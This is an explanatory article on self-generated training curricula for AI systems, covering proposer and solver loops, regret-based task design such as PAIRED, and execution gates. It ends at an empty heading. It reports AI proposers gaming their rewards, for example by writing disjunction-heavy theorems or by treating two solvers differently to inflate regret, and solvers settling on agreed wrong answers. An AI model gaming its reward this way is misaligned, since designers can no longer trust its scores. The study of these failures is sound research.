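# Impossible, trivial and degenerate tasks in self-generated training curricula

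## How models set their own training tasks, and six ways this goes wrong

A self-generated training curriculum consists of practice tasks that an AI system creates for itself as it learns. One model or algorithm, the proposer, invents tasks, and another, the solver, attempts them and learns from the results. In many systems, the two are copies of a single language model given different instructions. The tasks can be mazes, positions for a robot arm to reach, programming exercises or theorems. The system can keep producing new tasks and make them harder as the solver improves. Without safeguards, however, proposers drift towards tasks that teach the solver little, and much of the research on these curricula is about how to prevent this.

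### The training loop

The loop has four steps: propose, attempt, check and update. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran a version of it for mathematical proof, starting with about 3,300 target theorems. For each target the solver had not yet proved, the proposer wrote a related but simpler theorem. The solver made eight attempts at every target and every new theorem. The researchers checked the attempts with Lean, a programming language whose compiler verifies proofs mechanically. Training then made the solver's valid proofs more probable and pushed the proposer towards the kinds of theorem that had scored highly, and the next round began. Many systems also discard malformed tasks before the solver sees them.

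Both updates are reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The learner's policy is its rule for choosing what to do. A robot's policy turns what it senses into movements, and a language model's policy assigns a probability to each possible answer. The reward is a number that scores the result. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) treats a question as a game with a single move, in which the policy produces an answer and receives a reward. Training then shifts the policy towards answers with a higher expected reward. A rollout is one complete attempt. The verifier, such as a proof checker, a set of software tests or a second model, decides whether a rollout succeeded.

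The solve rate, p, is the fraction of the current solver's attempts at a task that succeed. Designers estimate it from a handful of rollouts, so the estimate is rough. If p is 0.3, eight independent attempts will all fail about 6% of the time (0.7⁸), and the task will look unsolvable.

Rewarding the solver is straightforward when a reliable verifier exists. Rewarding the proposer is harder because the verifier can't check whether a task was worth setting. Most language-model systems therefore base the proposer's reward on the solve rate, rewarding tasks that the solver sometimes fails.

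### Why identical scores teach nothing

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which became a standard way to train language models on rewards like these. The method it simplified relies on a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect, so that training can tell a good result from a merely usual one. GRPO does without the second model. The solver answers the same question several times, and each answer competes with the average of its own group:

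advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of eight answers are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The question then contributes nothing to the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the model's internal numbers.

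*DAPO* (2025), an open account of large-scale training on mathematics, reports that the share of questions the model gets right on every attempt keeps growing during training, which leaves fewer useful questions in each batch. The remedy was to keep drawing questions until the batch contained only those the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. This change, added after several others, raised the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50.

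A proposer can lose its training signal in the same way. When Bailey and colleagues trained their solver with a related group-based method, its answers became nearly uniform, and solve rates clustered at 0 and 1. Their proposer got no reward for tasks at either extreme, so it had almost nothing to learn from. Partial credit is one remedy. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), the proposer records checkpoints along a long task, and a solver that reaches some of them scores higher than one that reaches none, even if both fail in the end.

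*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes GRPO as a natural curriculum, since only tasks at the edge of the solver's ability move the model. Tasks at the two extremes teach nothing but still take up places in the batch, which makes its gradient weaker and noisier, according to *DAPO*. The description also overstates the value of the tasks in between, because guessing games and questions with unreliable answer keys produce mixed scores no matter how long the solver trains.

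### Why anyone automates task-setting

For a long time people wrote the training tasks, which was slow in robotics. Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, wanted a simulated robot arm to rearrange objects into any layout a person might ask for. Collecting goals by hand was too expensive. Scattering objects over the table at random was easy, but it almost never produced an interesting goal, such as a block held in the air. For language models, the shortage has moved from answers to questions. Chen and colleagues point out that methods that don't use human answers still need people to write good questions. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, make the broader point that the best human-made data is running out.

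A fixed collection of tasks also has a problem that more money does not fix. Its easy tasks soon reach a solve rate of 1 and its hardest ones stay at 0, and the solver learns nothing from either. The designer wants a source of tasks that get harder as the solver improves.

The first modern versions came from robotics and navigation research. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) describes two policies, "Alice" and "Bob", that take turns controlling the same simulated body. Alice acts and then stops, and Bob must undo or repeat what Alice did. Alice's reward is proportional to the time Bob takes minus the time Alice took, and never falls below zero. Because taking longer lowers Alice's reward, its best choice is the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do. In a toy corridor of 25 positions, an Alice that moved at random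 helped Bob at first but later held it back, because random steps seldom lead far from the start. A trained Alice set longer and longer journeys.

In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also from 2017, Florensa, Held and colleagues trained a network to propose target positions that a simulated robot currently reached between 10% and 90% of the time. In 2020, PAIRED extended the idea from goals to whole environments, such as mazes. Plappert and colleagues then trained their robot arm only on goals from a second policy, and it later stacked blocks and set a table without having practised either task.

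In 2025, R-Zero and *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the scheme to language models, training them on problems they generated themselves, with no human examples. The early results were encouraging, though some of the gains have simple explanations. A small model that Chen and colleagues gave only a topic improved from 79% to 95% accuracy on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. But a control run that rewarded only correct formatting reached 83% and 55%, so much of the algebra gain probably came from better formatting. By October 2026 the method had spread to longer tasks. *Explorer-Zero* trained agents without human-written tasks and beat the strongest rival self-play method by almost 19 percentage points on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores.

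### Six failures

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reviews several loops in which models set their own training tasks, improved for a few rounds, and then stalled or declined. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, cites a study which found that these loops collapse by default whenever the filter on incoming tasks fails or the reward no longer reflects reality. The six causes of these failures are impossible tasks, trivial tasks, repetition, unlearnable randomness, wrong answer labels and reward gaming.

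A minimax adversary, a proposer rewarded only for making the solver score as low as possible, should be expected to set impossible tasks. For example, it can wall in the exit of a maze so that the solver always fails. Impossible tasks also arise by accident. Bailey and colleagues drew their target theorems from a collection that software had translated from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. Before training, they removed about a third of a sample of 5,000 because a language model judged those theorems unprovable due to translation errors, which left 3,323.

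Trivial tasks, at the other extreme, are those the solver already gets right every time. Zhao and colleagues tried to make their programming tasks harder by having the model build new programs on top of old ones. Often the new program just returned the old one's result, so the task looked more complex but was no harder.

Repetition is harder to notice because each task may be good by itself. Yu and colleagues had several language models write 1,000 queries each without starting examples, and measured the variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a set contains. The most varied model, DeepSeek-V4, scored 12. Drawing on a pool of human-written instructions raised the highest score to 29. The models had not yet had any self-play training, so a proposer may start with a narrow range of tasks, and training on its own output can narrow that range further. The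 result is usually called diversity collapse.

The fourth failure, unlearnable randomness, occurs when no skill can control a task's outcome. Florensa and colleagues explicitly assume that if a robot can reach a goal at all, some policy reaches it reliably. This is reasonable for a robot in a simulated maze but false for a coin toss. Their method would keep training on the coin toss forever, because its success rate of one half falls between 10% and 90%. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, gives the same warning about measures of intermediate difficulty in general. Randomness can also depend on the learner. Liu and colleagues stress that data that looks like noise to a weak learner can contain structure that a stronger one can use.

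Answer labels can be wrong when no outside verifier exists. The proposer could supply an answer with each question, but Chen and colleagues note that there is no reason to trust it over the solver's when both come from the same model. For arithmetic and algebra, they instead use a pseudo-label, which treats the answer that most of the solver's attempts agree on as correct. If the solver makes the same mistake most of the time, training rewards the mistake. Yu and colleagues trained two mathematics models on pseudo-labels. In three rounds, one rose from 37.1 to 40.3 and the other from 45.3 to 50.6, but further rounds added little or made the models worse. They attribute this to accumulated labelling errors, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm it, because they would also level off if the tasks had become too easy.

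The last failure is reward gaming, in which the proposer earns a high reward without serving the reward's purpose. When Bailey and colleagues rewarded their proposer for difficulty alone, it began writing theorems whose conclusions were long chains of alternatives joined by "or". Eventually more than 80% of its theorems had this form, compared with fewer than 10% of the targets. They were hard enough to earn the reward but did little to help the solver prove the targets. Gaming can also cause the other failures, because a task that depends on a coin toss or has a faulty answer key may be the easiest way to produce a solve rate that earns a high reward.

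### Six tasks as a running example

We can compare safeguards using six imaginary tasks. Each has a current solve rate and a best achievable rate, the rate an ideal solver would reach with the same information.

| Task | Description | Present solve rate | Best achievable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trivial task | 1 | 1 |
| B | Impossible task | 0 | 0 |
| C | Calling the toss of a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
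| D | Learnable maze | 0.3 | 1 |
| E | Copy of D with the places renamed | 0.3 | 1 |
| F | Solvable task that this solver has never solved | 0 | 1 |

A good curriculum would include D now and F later. The solver succeeds at D three times in ten, which gives training some successes to reinforce and leaves plenty of room to improve. It could learn even more from F, but it always fails at F now, so it has no successful attempt to learn from. F becomes useful once practice on D, or on something between the two, has made an occasional success likely. The solver can't learn anything more from A, or anything at all from B. Practice doesn't help with C, because no way of calling a fair coin is right more than half the time. E is the same maze as D under other names, so it would be as good a choice if D were not there, but a solver that has mastered D gains almost nothing from it.

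Wrong labels and reward gaming don't have their own rows because they corrupt the scores and can affect any task. A faulty answer key for task A would mark every correct answer wrong, lowering its solve rate from 1 to 0 and making it look exactly like task B.

Rollouts measure only the current solve rate, and the designer usually doesn't know the best achievable rate. The solver scores the same on B and F, although one is worthless and the other is where the curriculum should end up. A single round of measurement also can't show that the 0.5 for the coin is permanent while the 0.3 for the maze is not.

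## Ruling out impossible tasks with regret

The most direct way to make a proposer generate hard tasks is to make it a minimax adversary, rewarded whenever the solver fails. In the running example, the adversary's reward is 1 − p. It gets 0 for task A and 0.7 for the maze D, but it gets the top reward of 1 for both B, which is impossible, and F, which the solver could eventually learn.

In practice, training tends to favor B over F. B is easier to produce, since one badly placed wall can cut off a goal, whereas a maze that is solvable but slightly too hard takes care to build. The reward for B also stays at 1, while the reward for F would fall if the solver learned F. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) measured the effect using an adversary that kept a pool of training tasks on which the solver scored badly. In most settings about 80% of the pool was unsolvable,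 compared with about 18% of the tasks from a random generator.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, saw the same thing happen to a simulated hopping robot. Their adversary applied forces to the robot's joints, and the limit on those forces rose from a tenth of the robot's own strength to all of it over 300 rounds of training. The robot's reward then fell to zero and stayed there.

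A simple remedy is to reward the adversary only for tasks that the solver sometimes solves. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes this version of 1 − p as a common reward for language-model proposers. It excludes B but also F, since both have a solve rate of 0. In *COvolve* (2026), a language model writes the environments and acts as a plain minimax adversary, so it can produce unsolvable levels. The paper suggests regret as a future way to avoid them.

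### Making the proposer go first

Sukhbaatar and colleagues had a different answer in 2017: the proposer must do each task before setting it. Their two policies, Alice and Bob, have these rewards:

Alice's reward = γ × max(0, t_B − t_A)

Bob's reward = −γ × t_B

Here t_A is the number of steps Alice takes before stopping, t_B is the number Bob takes, and γ is a constant that keeps these rewards on the same scale as those of the real task. Alice and Bob share a fixed number of steps, t_max. If Bob runs out of time, t_B is set to t_max − t_A, the number of steps Alice left.

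One of the mazes used by Sukhbaatar and colleagues had a limit of 80 steps. If Alice walks for 10 steps and Bob fails, t_B is 70 and Alice receives a reward of 60γ. If Alice walks for 30 steps and Bob fails, t_B is 50 and the reward is only 20γ. From 40 steps onwards the reward is zero, so when Bob fails, Alice receives the most for short tasks. The maze contained a light switch, a key and a door. Alice at first touched none of these objects, then one, and later two or three.

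Alice's demonstration guarantees that Bob can do the task, because he controls the same body and can reach the same result by repeating her actions. This holds only if the environment can return to its starting state and the same actions always have the same effect. When Bob instead has to undo what Alice did, her demonstration is much weaker evidence that he can. Some changes are easy to make but slow or impossible to reverse, and Alice could earn a high reward by setting the same one repeatedly. Undoing a task can also be easier than doing it. The experiment with a car that had to climb out of a valley used only the repeat version, because undoing the climb just means rolling back down.

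Solvable tasks may also lack variety. Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that Bob should end up knowing the fastest route between any two states. Their argument assumes a finite world without randomness and policies that store a separate entry for every situation. Suppose neither policy can improve while the other stays the same. Alice must then be earning nothing, because a positive reward would mean Bob was slower than Alice on some task and could improve. Bob must also be as fast as possible everywhere, or Alice could earn a reward by demonstrating a quicker route.

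The argument doesn't apply to real training, which makes small adjustments to neural networks. Alice's reward favours the single hardest task for Bob, so she has no incentive to cover the range of things that Bob finds hard. When the two controlled a swimming worm, Alice mostly taught Bob to move in one direction.

A further limit is that the curriculum can't go beyond what Alice has managed to do, because Alice can set F only after reaching its end state, perhaps by luck. Dennis and colleagues also point out that Alice chooses paths through an existing environment and can't design a new one. They wanted a proposer that could build the maze itself, so they needed another way to show that a maze was solvable.

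### Regret and minimax regret

Their answer was to reward the proposer for regret, the gap between the best score anyone could get on a task and the score the solver actually gets:

regret = best achievable score − solver's score

If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, regret is the best achievable success rate minus the agent's own success rate, p. An impossible task has zero regret because both rates are zero.

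The idea comes from decision theory, which has several rules for making choices when the probabilities are unknown. Dennis and colleagues match each rule to a way of generating tasks. A minimax adversary corresponds to Abraham Wald's rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Domain randomisation, which draws tasks at random, corresponds to Laplace's rule of treating all possibilities as equally likely. Leonard Savage's rule, minimax regret, is to choose the policy whose largest regret on any task is smallest.

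In one of their examples, a cautious policy scores 0 in both of two environments, while a bold one scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Wald's rule picks the cautious policy because its worst score is 0, which is better than the bold policy's −1. Savage's rule picks the bold policy because its largest regret is 1, while the cautious policy's is 100.

Averages can mislead as well. Suppose a reliable policy scores 75 in each of five environments, while each of five rivals scores 0 in a different environment and 100 in the other four. Each rival averages 80, so Laplace's rule ranks it above the reliable policy, even though it fails in one environment. The reliable policy's largest regret is 25, and each rival's is 100.

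Calculating regret requires the best achievable score, which the designer usually doesn't know. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) notes that finding the true regret would require an oracle. Replay methods estimate regret from the solver's own record, while Dennis and colleagues trained a second solver to estimate it.

### How PAIRED estimates regret

Their method, PAIRED, trains three policies together. The protagonist is the solver that the designer wants to improve. The antagonist is a second solver on the adversary's side, and the adversary proposes the tasks. Each round has four steps:

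1. The adversary builds a task. In the maze experiments it places the solver, then the goal, and then up to 50 walls, one at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the task several times.
3. The system estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return, where a return is the total reward from one attempt.
4. Training pushes the adversary and the antagonist to increase this estimate and the protagonist to reduce it.

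The adversary no longer gains anything by walling in the goal, because the antagonist fails too and the difference between the two solvers' rewards is zero. Using the antagonist's best attempt instead of its average made the regret signal less noisy and gave the adversary more credit for mazes that were difficult but solvable. In some runs, training both solvers on the ordinary maze reward instead of regret led them to learn more complex behaviour, but the adversary always trained on regret.

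Here is how four of the example tasks score:

| Task | Minimax reward (1 − p) | True regret | PAIRED estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, trivial | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, impossible | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D, learnable maze | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 if the antagonist succeeds at least once |
| F, solvable but never solved | 1 | 1 | 0 until the antagonist solves it, then 1 |

The estimate for D depends on luck. An antagonist with the same 0.3 solve rate fails four attempts in a row about 24% of the time. The estimate is then 0 − 0.3 = −0.3. Dennis and colleagues counted negative estimates as zero in their best runs. Luck can also make the estimate too high, which matters for games of chance like C.

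For F, the error in the estimate is partly useful. F has higher true regret than D, but the protagonist can't learn from F yet. PAIRED favours D over F for as long as the antagonist also fails at F. The drawback is that PAIRED can't distinguish F from B during this time, and the adversary gets no reward for moving towards F.

A bonus for speed helps keep the tasks from getting too hard. In the mazes, reaching the goal earned 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit). With a limit of 250 steps, an antagonist scores 0.91 on a maze it solves in 25 steps and 0.28 on one it solves in 200. If the protagonist fails both, the first maze gives the adversary more than three times the reward of the second. The adversary therefore earns the most from the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Once the protagonist learns that maze, the adversary has to find a harder one.

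### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 1 in the PAIRED paper gives three conditions under which minimising the largest regret produces a solver that succeeds wherever success is possible. Every outcome must count as either a success or a failure, with every success scoring higher than every failure. The gap between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the spread of scores within either group. Finally, there must be a single policy that succeeds on every solvable task.

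If the gap is C, a policy that succeeds on every solvable task has a regret below C, even if it succeeds less efficiently than the best possible policy or fails an impossible task with a slightly lower score. A policy that fails a solvable task has a regret of at least C on that task, so it can't have the smallest worst-case regret.

A score of 1 for success and 0 for failure meets the condition on gaps, because the spread within each group is zero and the gap between them is 1. The speed bonus in the mazes violates this condition. Successes there score between 0.1 and almost 1, a spread of about 0.9, and failures score 0, so the gap is only 0.1. The theorem therefore does not cover that reward, and a solver minimising its worst regret could in principle accept failure on a long maze worth at most 0.3 to avoid being slow on short ones. The last condition can also fail. For example, two tasks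 may look identical to the solver but need different actions, which leaves regret that no training can remove.

A second theorem connects the rule to the training loop. It shows that the protagonist follows a minimax-regret policy if the three policies reach a Nash equilibrium, where none can do better by changing alone, and if the adversary and antagonist also cannot do better against this protagonist by changing together. Equilibrium alone guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every task, which is a low bar if the antagonist is weak. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that policies that learn together may never reach an equilibrium.

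### The maze experiments

The evidence for PAIRED comes mainly from mazes on a grid with 169 free cells. The solver could see only a five-by-five area, so it had to explore. Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with domain randomisation, which placed everything at random, and with a minimax adversary of the same design but with no antagonist. They also tried a version with several minimax adversaries and solvers, and ran each experiment with five random seeds.

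PAIRED began with mazes that had few walls and short paths, then gradually added walls and lengthened the paths, and its solvers learned to complete longer mazes. The random mazes stayed much the same throughout training because nothing adapted them to the solver. Solvers facing minimax adversaries, even several adversaries, completed mazes of about the same length as solvers trained on random mazes did.

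The researchers then tested the solvers on mazes they had never seen. All the methods did well on simple layouts, although minimax training was clearly worse on one with 50 walls. Two harder layouts, which a person had designed, separated the methods:

| Test layout | PAIRED | Minimax | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure covers 50 attempts, ten by each of five trained solvers, so 18% means nine successes. This is much better than the other methods, but a solver that fails 82% of the time is far from the one Theorem 1 describes.

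The hopping robot experiment also supports using regret. The PAIRED adversary kept the task solvable under the same rising force limit that let the minimax adversary drive the reward to zero. The resulting policy also coped better with changes in friction and in the robot's mass.

Regret did not help in one alternative design, in which the adversary went through the grid cell by cell, choosing each time whether to place the solver, the goal, a wall or nothing. The shortest path through the mazes that solvers completed averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the design the researchers kept. They suspect that an untrained adversary of this kind produced mostly impossible mazes. When both solvers fail on every maze, the estimated regret is always zero, so the adversary gets no signal to guide it towards a solvable one. The researchers advise making sure that even a random adversary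 produces some feasible tasks.

### Why learned adversaries were unstable

Later researchers often found PAIRED weaker than its theory suggested. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) explains that the adversary itself faces a hard learning problem. It must make dozens of choices before it gets a reward, and that reward doesn't show which walls mattered. The two solvers also keep changing, so a maze that earned a high reward earlier in training may earn nothing later.

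They identified two common failures. The first is entropy collapse, in which the adversary settles on a narrow set of designs before exploring the alternatives. Entropy measures how spread out a policy's choices are. In one set of maze experiments, the adversary's mazes became emptier as training went on.

The other failure is that the protagonist falls behind. In a car-racing game, the adversary found tracks early on that the antagonist could drive but the protagonist could not. The adversary kept earning regret from very simple tracks, so it had no incentive to make more interesting ones. After five million steps, the protagonist still couldn't drive round tracks that were easy for the antagonist, even though both had trained on the same tracks with the same algorithm. Task F can cause the same problem. Once the antagonist solves it, F yields the maximum regret, but the protagonist still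 has no success to learn from.

Mediratta and colleagues tested a remedy for each failure. An entropy bonus rewards the adversary and both solvers for varying their choices. Behaviour cloning trains the protagonist to imitate the antagonist, which by design can often do tasks that the protagonist can't. In the two-way version, the antagonist also imitates the protagonist. The results below are average solve rates on 12 unseen mazes and average scores on 20 unseen racetracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits.

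| Method | Mazes, trained with 25 walls | Mazes, trained with 0–60 walls | Racing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original PAIRED | 0.24 | 0.21 | 26 |
| With entropy bonus | 0.45 | 0.52 | 498 |
| With one-way cloning | 0.18 | 0.49 | 129 |
| With two-way cloning | 0.18 | 0.11 | 220 |
| With bonus and one-way cloning | 0.59 | 0.47 | 386 |
| With bonus and two-way cloning | 0.39 | 0.45 | 641 |
| Replay method used for comparison | 0.64 | 0.61 | 531 |

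The entropy bonus helped in all three settings, and much of PAIRED's poor performance seems to come from running it without one. Cloning was less reliable, since on its own it made the solver worse in the sparse mazes, and the best version differed between settings. With the right combination, PAIRED beat the replay method at racing and came close to it in the mazes, but finding that combination took a separate search for each game.

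The researchers also replaced the learned adversary with one that edited levels at random and kept those with high estimated regret. This method scored 0.50 in the mazes with up to 60 walls, about the same as the entropy bonus, which suggests that a learned adversary added little there.

An adversary that can tell the two solvers apart has another way to raise its reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotics trial in which the PAIRED team let the adversary change the resistance of the joints while the robot was moving. The adversary appeared to recognise which solver it was facing, making the task easier for the antagonist and much harder for the protagonist. The estimated regret went up, but training didn't work. The team never established how the adversary told the solvers apart, though they may have visited different positions often enough to be distinguishable.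 This could not happen in the hopping-robot experiment, because the adversary's only input was the time step and it applied the same forces to both solvers.

### Building tasks piece by piece

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) introduces DEGen, a method in which the adversary fills in each part of an empty level as the solver comes to see it, rather than building the whole level in advance. The adversary gets a share of its reward for each part, so it can learn which choices made the level difficult. It also doesn't have to build parts that the solver never sees.

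DEGen estimates regret without an antagonist, using the solver's own predictions of how much reward lies ahead. If a prediction at some point was higher than the reward the solver went on to get, the solver could probably have done better. These predictions can be too optimistic, which might make an impossible level look valuable. Mead and colleagues therefore give a score of zero to any level the solver has never solved, which excludes F along with B.

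In ordinary mazes, DEGen performed as well as the replay methods, while an adversary that built the whole maze in advance did worse than every other method. DEGen did better than the replay methods when some mazes required the solver to fetch a key and open a door. Random generators seldom produce such mazes, especially on large grids, and DEGen's lead grew as the grid increased from 13 cells across to 17 and 21. Training with DEGen took about four times as long as with the replay methods, so the replay methods are a better choice for small environments.

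### Regret for language models

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies regret to language models, with a hint in place of the antagonist. One model writes a training environment as a computer program, together with a hint such as a sketch of part of the solution. The same model then attempts the task with and without the hint, and the proposer's reward is the difference between the two scores. The reward is zero for a trivial task, which the model can solve without the hint, and for an impossible one, which it can't solve even with the hint. Task F can produce a reward as soon as a hint makes it solvable, even if no second solver has succeeded by luck.

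A model with 30 billion parameters trained this way scored 5.3 points higher, on average over eight tests of mathematics, science, code and reasoning, than the best alternative that used a fixed set of environments. The hint-based reward also did better than one based on the solver's recent progress. The system's results also depend on basing new environments on real documents and keeping a memory of earlier ones, both of which the researchers found critical. The reward itself depends on what the hint gives away. If a task asks for a random password and the hint reveals it, the estimated regret is at its maximum, although practice would not help the solver succeed without the hint.

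## Checking each task before it enters training

Rewards based on the solver's score, including regret, are useful only if the score is meaningful. If a program crashes or the answer key is wrong, the solver's failures don't show how hard the task is. Many systems therefore use a data gate, a filter that admits only some of the proposer's tasks to the training pool.

The check must at least confirm that a task runs, has one correct answer or a reliable test for correct answers, and gives the same result when run again. Programming tasks suit this check because a computer can perform it on every proposed task with little compute.

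### How Absolute Zero builds and checks a task

Zhao and colleagues built Absolute Zero around a program, an input, and the output that the program produces from that input. Hiding one of the three creates a task:

- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that would produce that output.
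- In induction, it sees five pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes the program.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes the program and the input but not the output. A Python interpreter runs the program to get the output, so the answer key doesn't depend on the model being right. Several inputs can lead to the same output, so in abduction the system runs the program on the solver's input and compares the result with the original output. For induction, the proposer takes an existing program and writes ten inputs and a description of the program. The solver sees five of the resulting input-output pairs, and its program must also work on the other five, so a program that only lists the visible answers fails.

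The gate first runs the program and checks that it returns something without an error. It then rejects programs that use certain Python modules, including those for random numbers, dates and operating system access. Finally, it runs the program a second time and rejects it if the output has changed. A proposal that fails counts as badly formatted and gives the proposer a reward of −1.

Running a program twice catches randomness only some of the time. A program that tosses a fair coin, like task C in the running example, gives the same result on both runs half the time. With ten runs, it would pass only once in 512 times. A program that behaves differently one time in a hundred passes the two-run check 98% of the time. Zhao and colleagues chose two runs to save computing power, and the ban on the random-number module stops the most obvious cases.

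Their published code also runs the program twice within a single Python process, so it can miss output that changes between processes. Python assigns each piece of text a number called a hash, and *Hashes in Python3.5 for tuples and frozensets*, a message on the Python developers' mailing list, shows that this number differs from one process to the next. The order in which Python prints a set of words depends on these hashes, so a program that prints such a set can pass the check and still give a different output the next time Python starts.

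The proposer earns 1 − p for an admitted task, where p is the solver's success rate, or nothing if the solver always fails or always succeeds. The system estimates p from eight attempts, so the highest reward is 0.875, for a task the solver gets right once. The coin toss C would earn 0.5 if it passed the gate. The gate controls what the solver can train on, because a valid task enters the pool whatever its reward. The reward only influences what the proposer writes next.

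After this training, a coding model with 7 billion parameters improved its average score from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests, although it had practised only on programs. Its overall average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on tasks selected by people. In a separate experiment with a general-purpose model, full training raised the average from 39.8 to 46.8. The average still reached 45.4 when the model wasn't trained in the proposer role. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require a trained proposer, which raises the question of how much the gate contributed.

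### What happens without the gate

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested this by switching the gate on and off under different rewards. They used a 4-billion-parameter language model as both proposer and solver, and the task was to predict the output of Python programs. With the gate on, a program entered the pool only if it ran and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, the pool accepted any response the system could parse.

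The researchers rewarded the solver either for matching the interpreter's output or for agreeing with itself. The agreement reward was the share of the solver's 16 answers to a task that matched the answer being scored. The proposer's reward was always 1 minus the solver's accuracy, but the researchers measured that accuracy against either the interpreter's output or an output the proposer had claimed.

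They repeated the experiments in a small language they designed, with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. For example, MAX(ADD(x, y), MUL(x, x)) gives 5 when x is 2 and y is 3. Each accepted pair of expression and input has exactly one answer, a whole number, and the model could not have learned the language in pretraining. If training collapsed here too, quirks of Python could not be the cause.

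| Answers used to reward the proposer | Solver's reward | Gate | Python accuracy | Small-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True answers | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Proposer's own | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True | True answers | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Proposer's own | True answers | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
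| Proposer's own | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Before training | | | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |

In Python, the gate mattered far more than the reward. All three runs with the gate reached at least 0.67, and all four without it ended below 0.01, much worse than the untrained model. The gated runs also improved at two related tasks, finding inputs and writing code, while the ungated runs collapsed on both.

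Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability under every reward they tried. But their gate relies on the Python interpreter, so even the runs that rewarded agreement used an outside check to choose tasks. The experiment doesn't show that a system could stay stable without one.

The results in the small language are less clear-cut. Each figure comes from 150 test problems, which gives a standard error of about four percentage points. The gains with the gate, from 0.53 to between 0.60 and 0.63, are modest relative to that error, and the ungated run's score of 0.58 is hard to distinguish from the gated scores. The falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are too large to be sampling error.

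### Two routes to collapse

The runs that rewarded agreement failed because a solver can give the same answer repeatedly without being right. Suppose nine of its 16 answers to a task are "4" and the other seven all differ. Each "4" gets a reward of 9/16 and each of the others gets 1/16, so training makes "4" more probable whether or not it is correct. Once all 16 answers are the same, the reward does nothing to correct the solver if that answer is wrong.

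Pu and colleagues tracked this by subtracting the solver's true accuracy from its agreement reward. In the ungated Python runs, the difference rose to about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, so the solver was earning almost the maximum reward while getting almost everything wrong. Once the solver had settled on shared wrong answers, faulty tasks earned higher rewards than sound ones, because agreement was easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks. Pseudo-labels carry a similar risk.

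Rewards for true answers failed in Python for a different reason. Without a gate, the proposer filled the pool with programs whose output depended on hashes, on how Python displays decimal numbers, or on side effects such as changes to stored data. The recorded answer for such a program is only one of several possible outputs, so a solver can lose the reward despite reasoning correctly, or earn it by guessing.

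This second kind of failure can't occur in the small language, because its expressions are never ambiguous. Solvers rewarded for true answers in that language stayed near their starting accuracy even with the gate off. The finding that no reward is sufficient without a gate therefore applies to Python but not to every environment. A language that guarantees a single answer doesn't need a gate to enforce one. Agreement rewards failed in both languages, so Python's ambiguities can't fully explain that failure.

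Pu and colleagues also found that giving the proposer access to true answers made the first kind of collapse happen faster. In the two ungated Python runs that rewarded agreement, the solver reached its false consensus in fewer steps when the proposer's reward used the interpreter's output than when it used the proposer's own claims. They call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox and explain that a proposer with true answers concentrates on clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver's attempts converge more easily. The reward for solving still does not depend on whether the shared answer is right, so better tasks only help the solver agree sooner.

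The evidence for this explanation is weak because it rests on the speed of two runs that both ended near zero. In the small language, the run with the better-informed proposer finished with higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18. With the gate on, both kinds of proposer led to the same Python accuracy, 0.67. Improving the proposer doesn't make up for a solver reward that ignores correctness, but these results are not a reason to keep true answers from the proposer.

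### How much leakage a gate can tolerate

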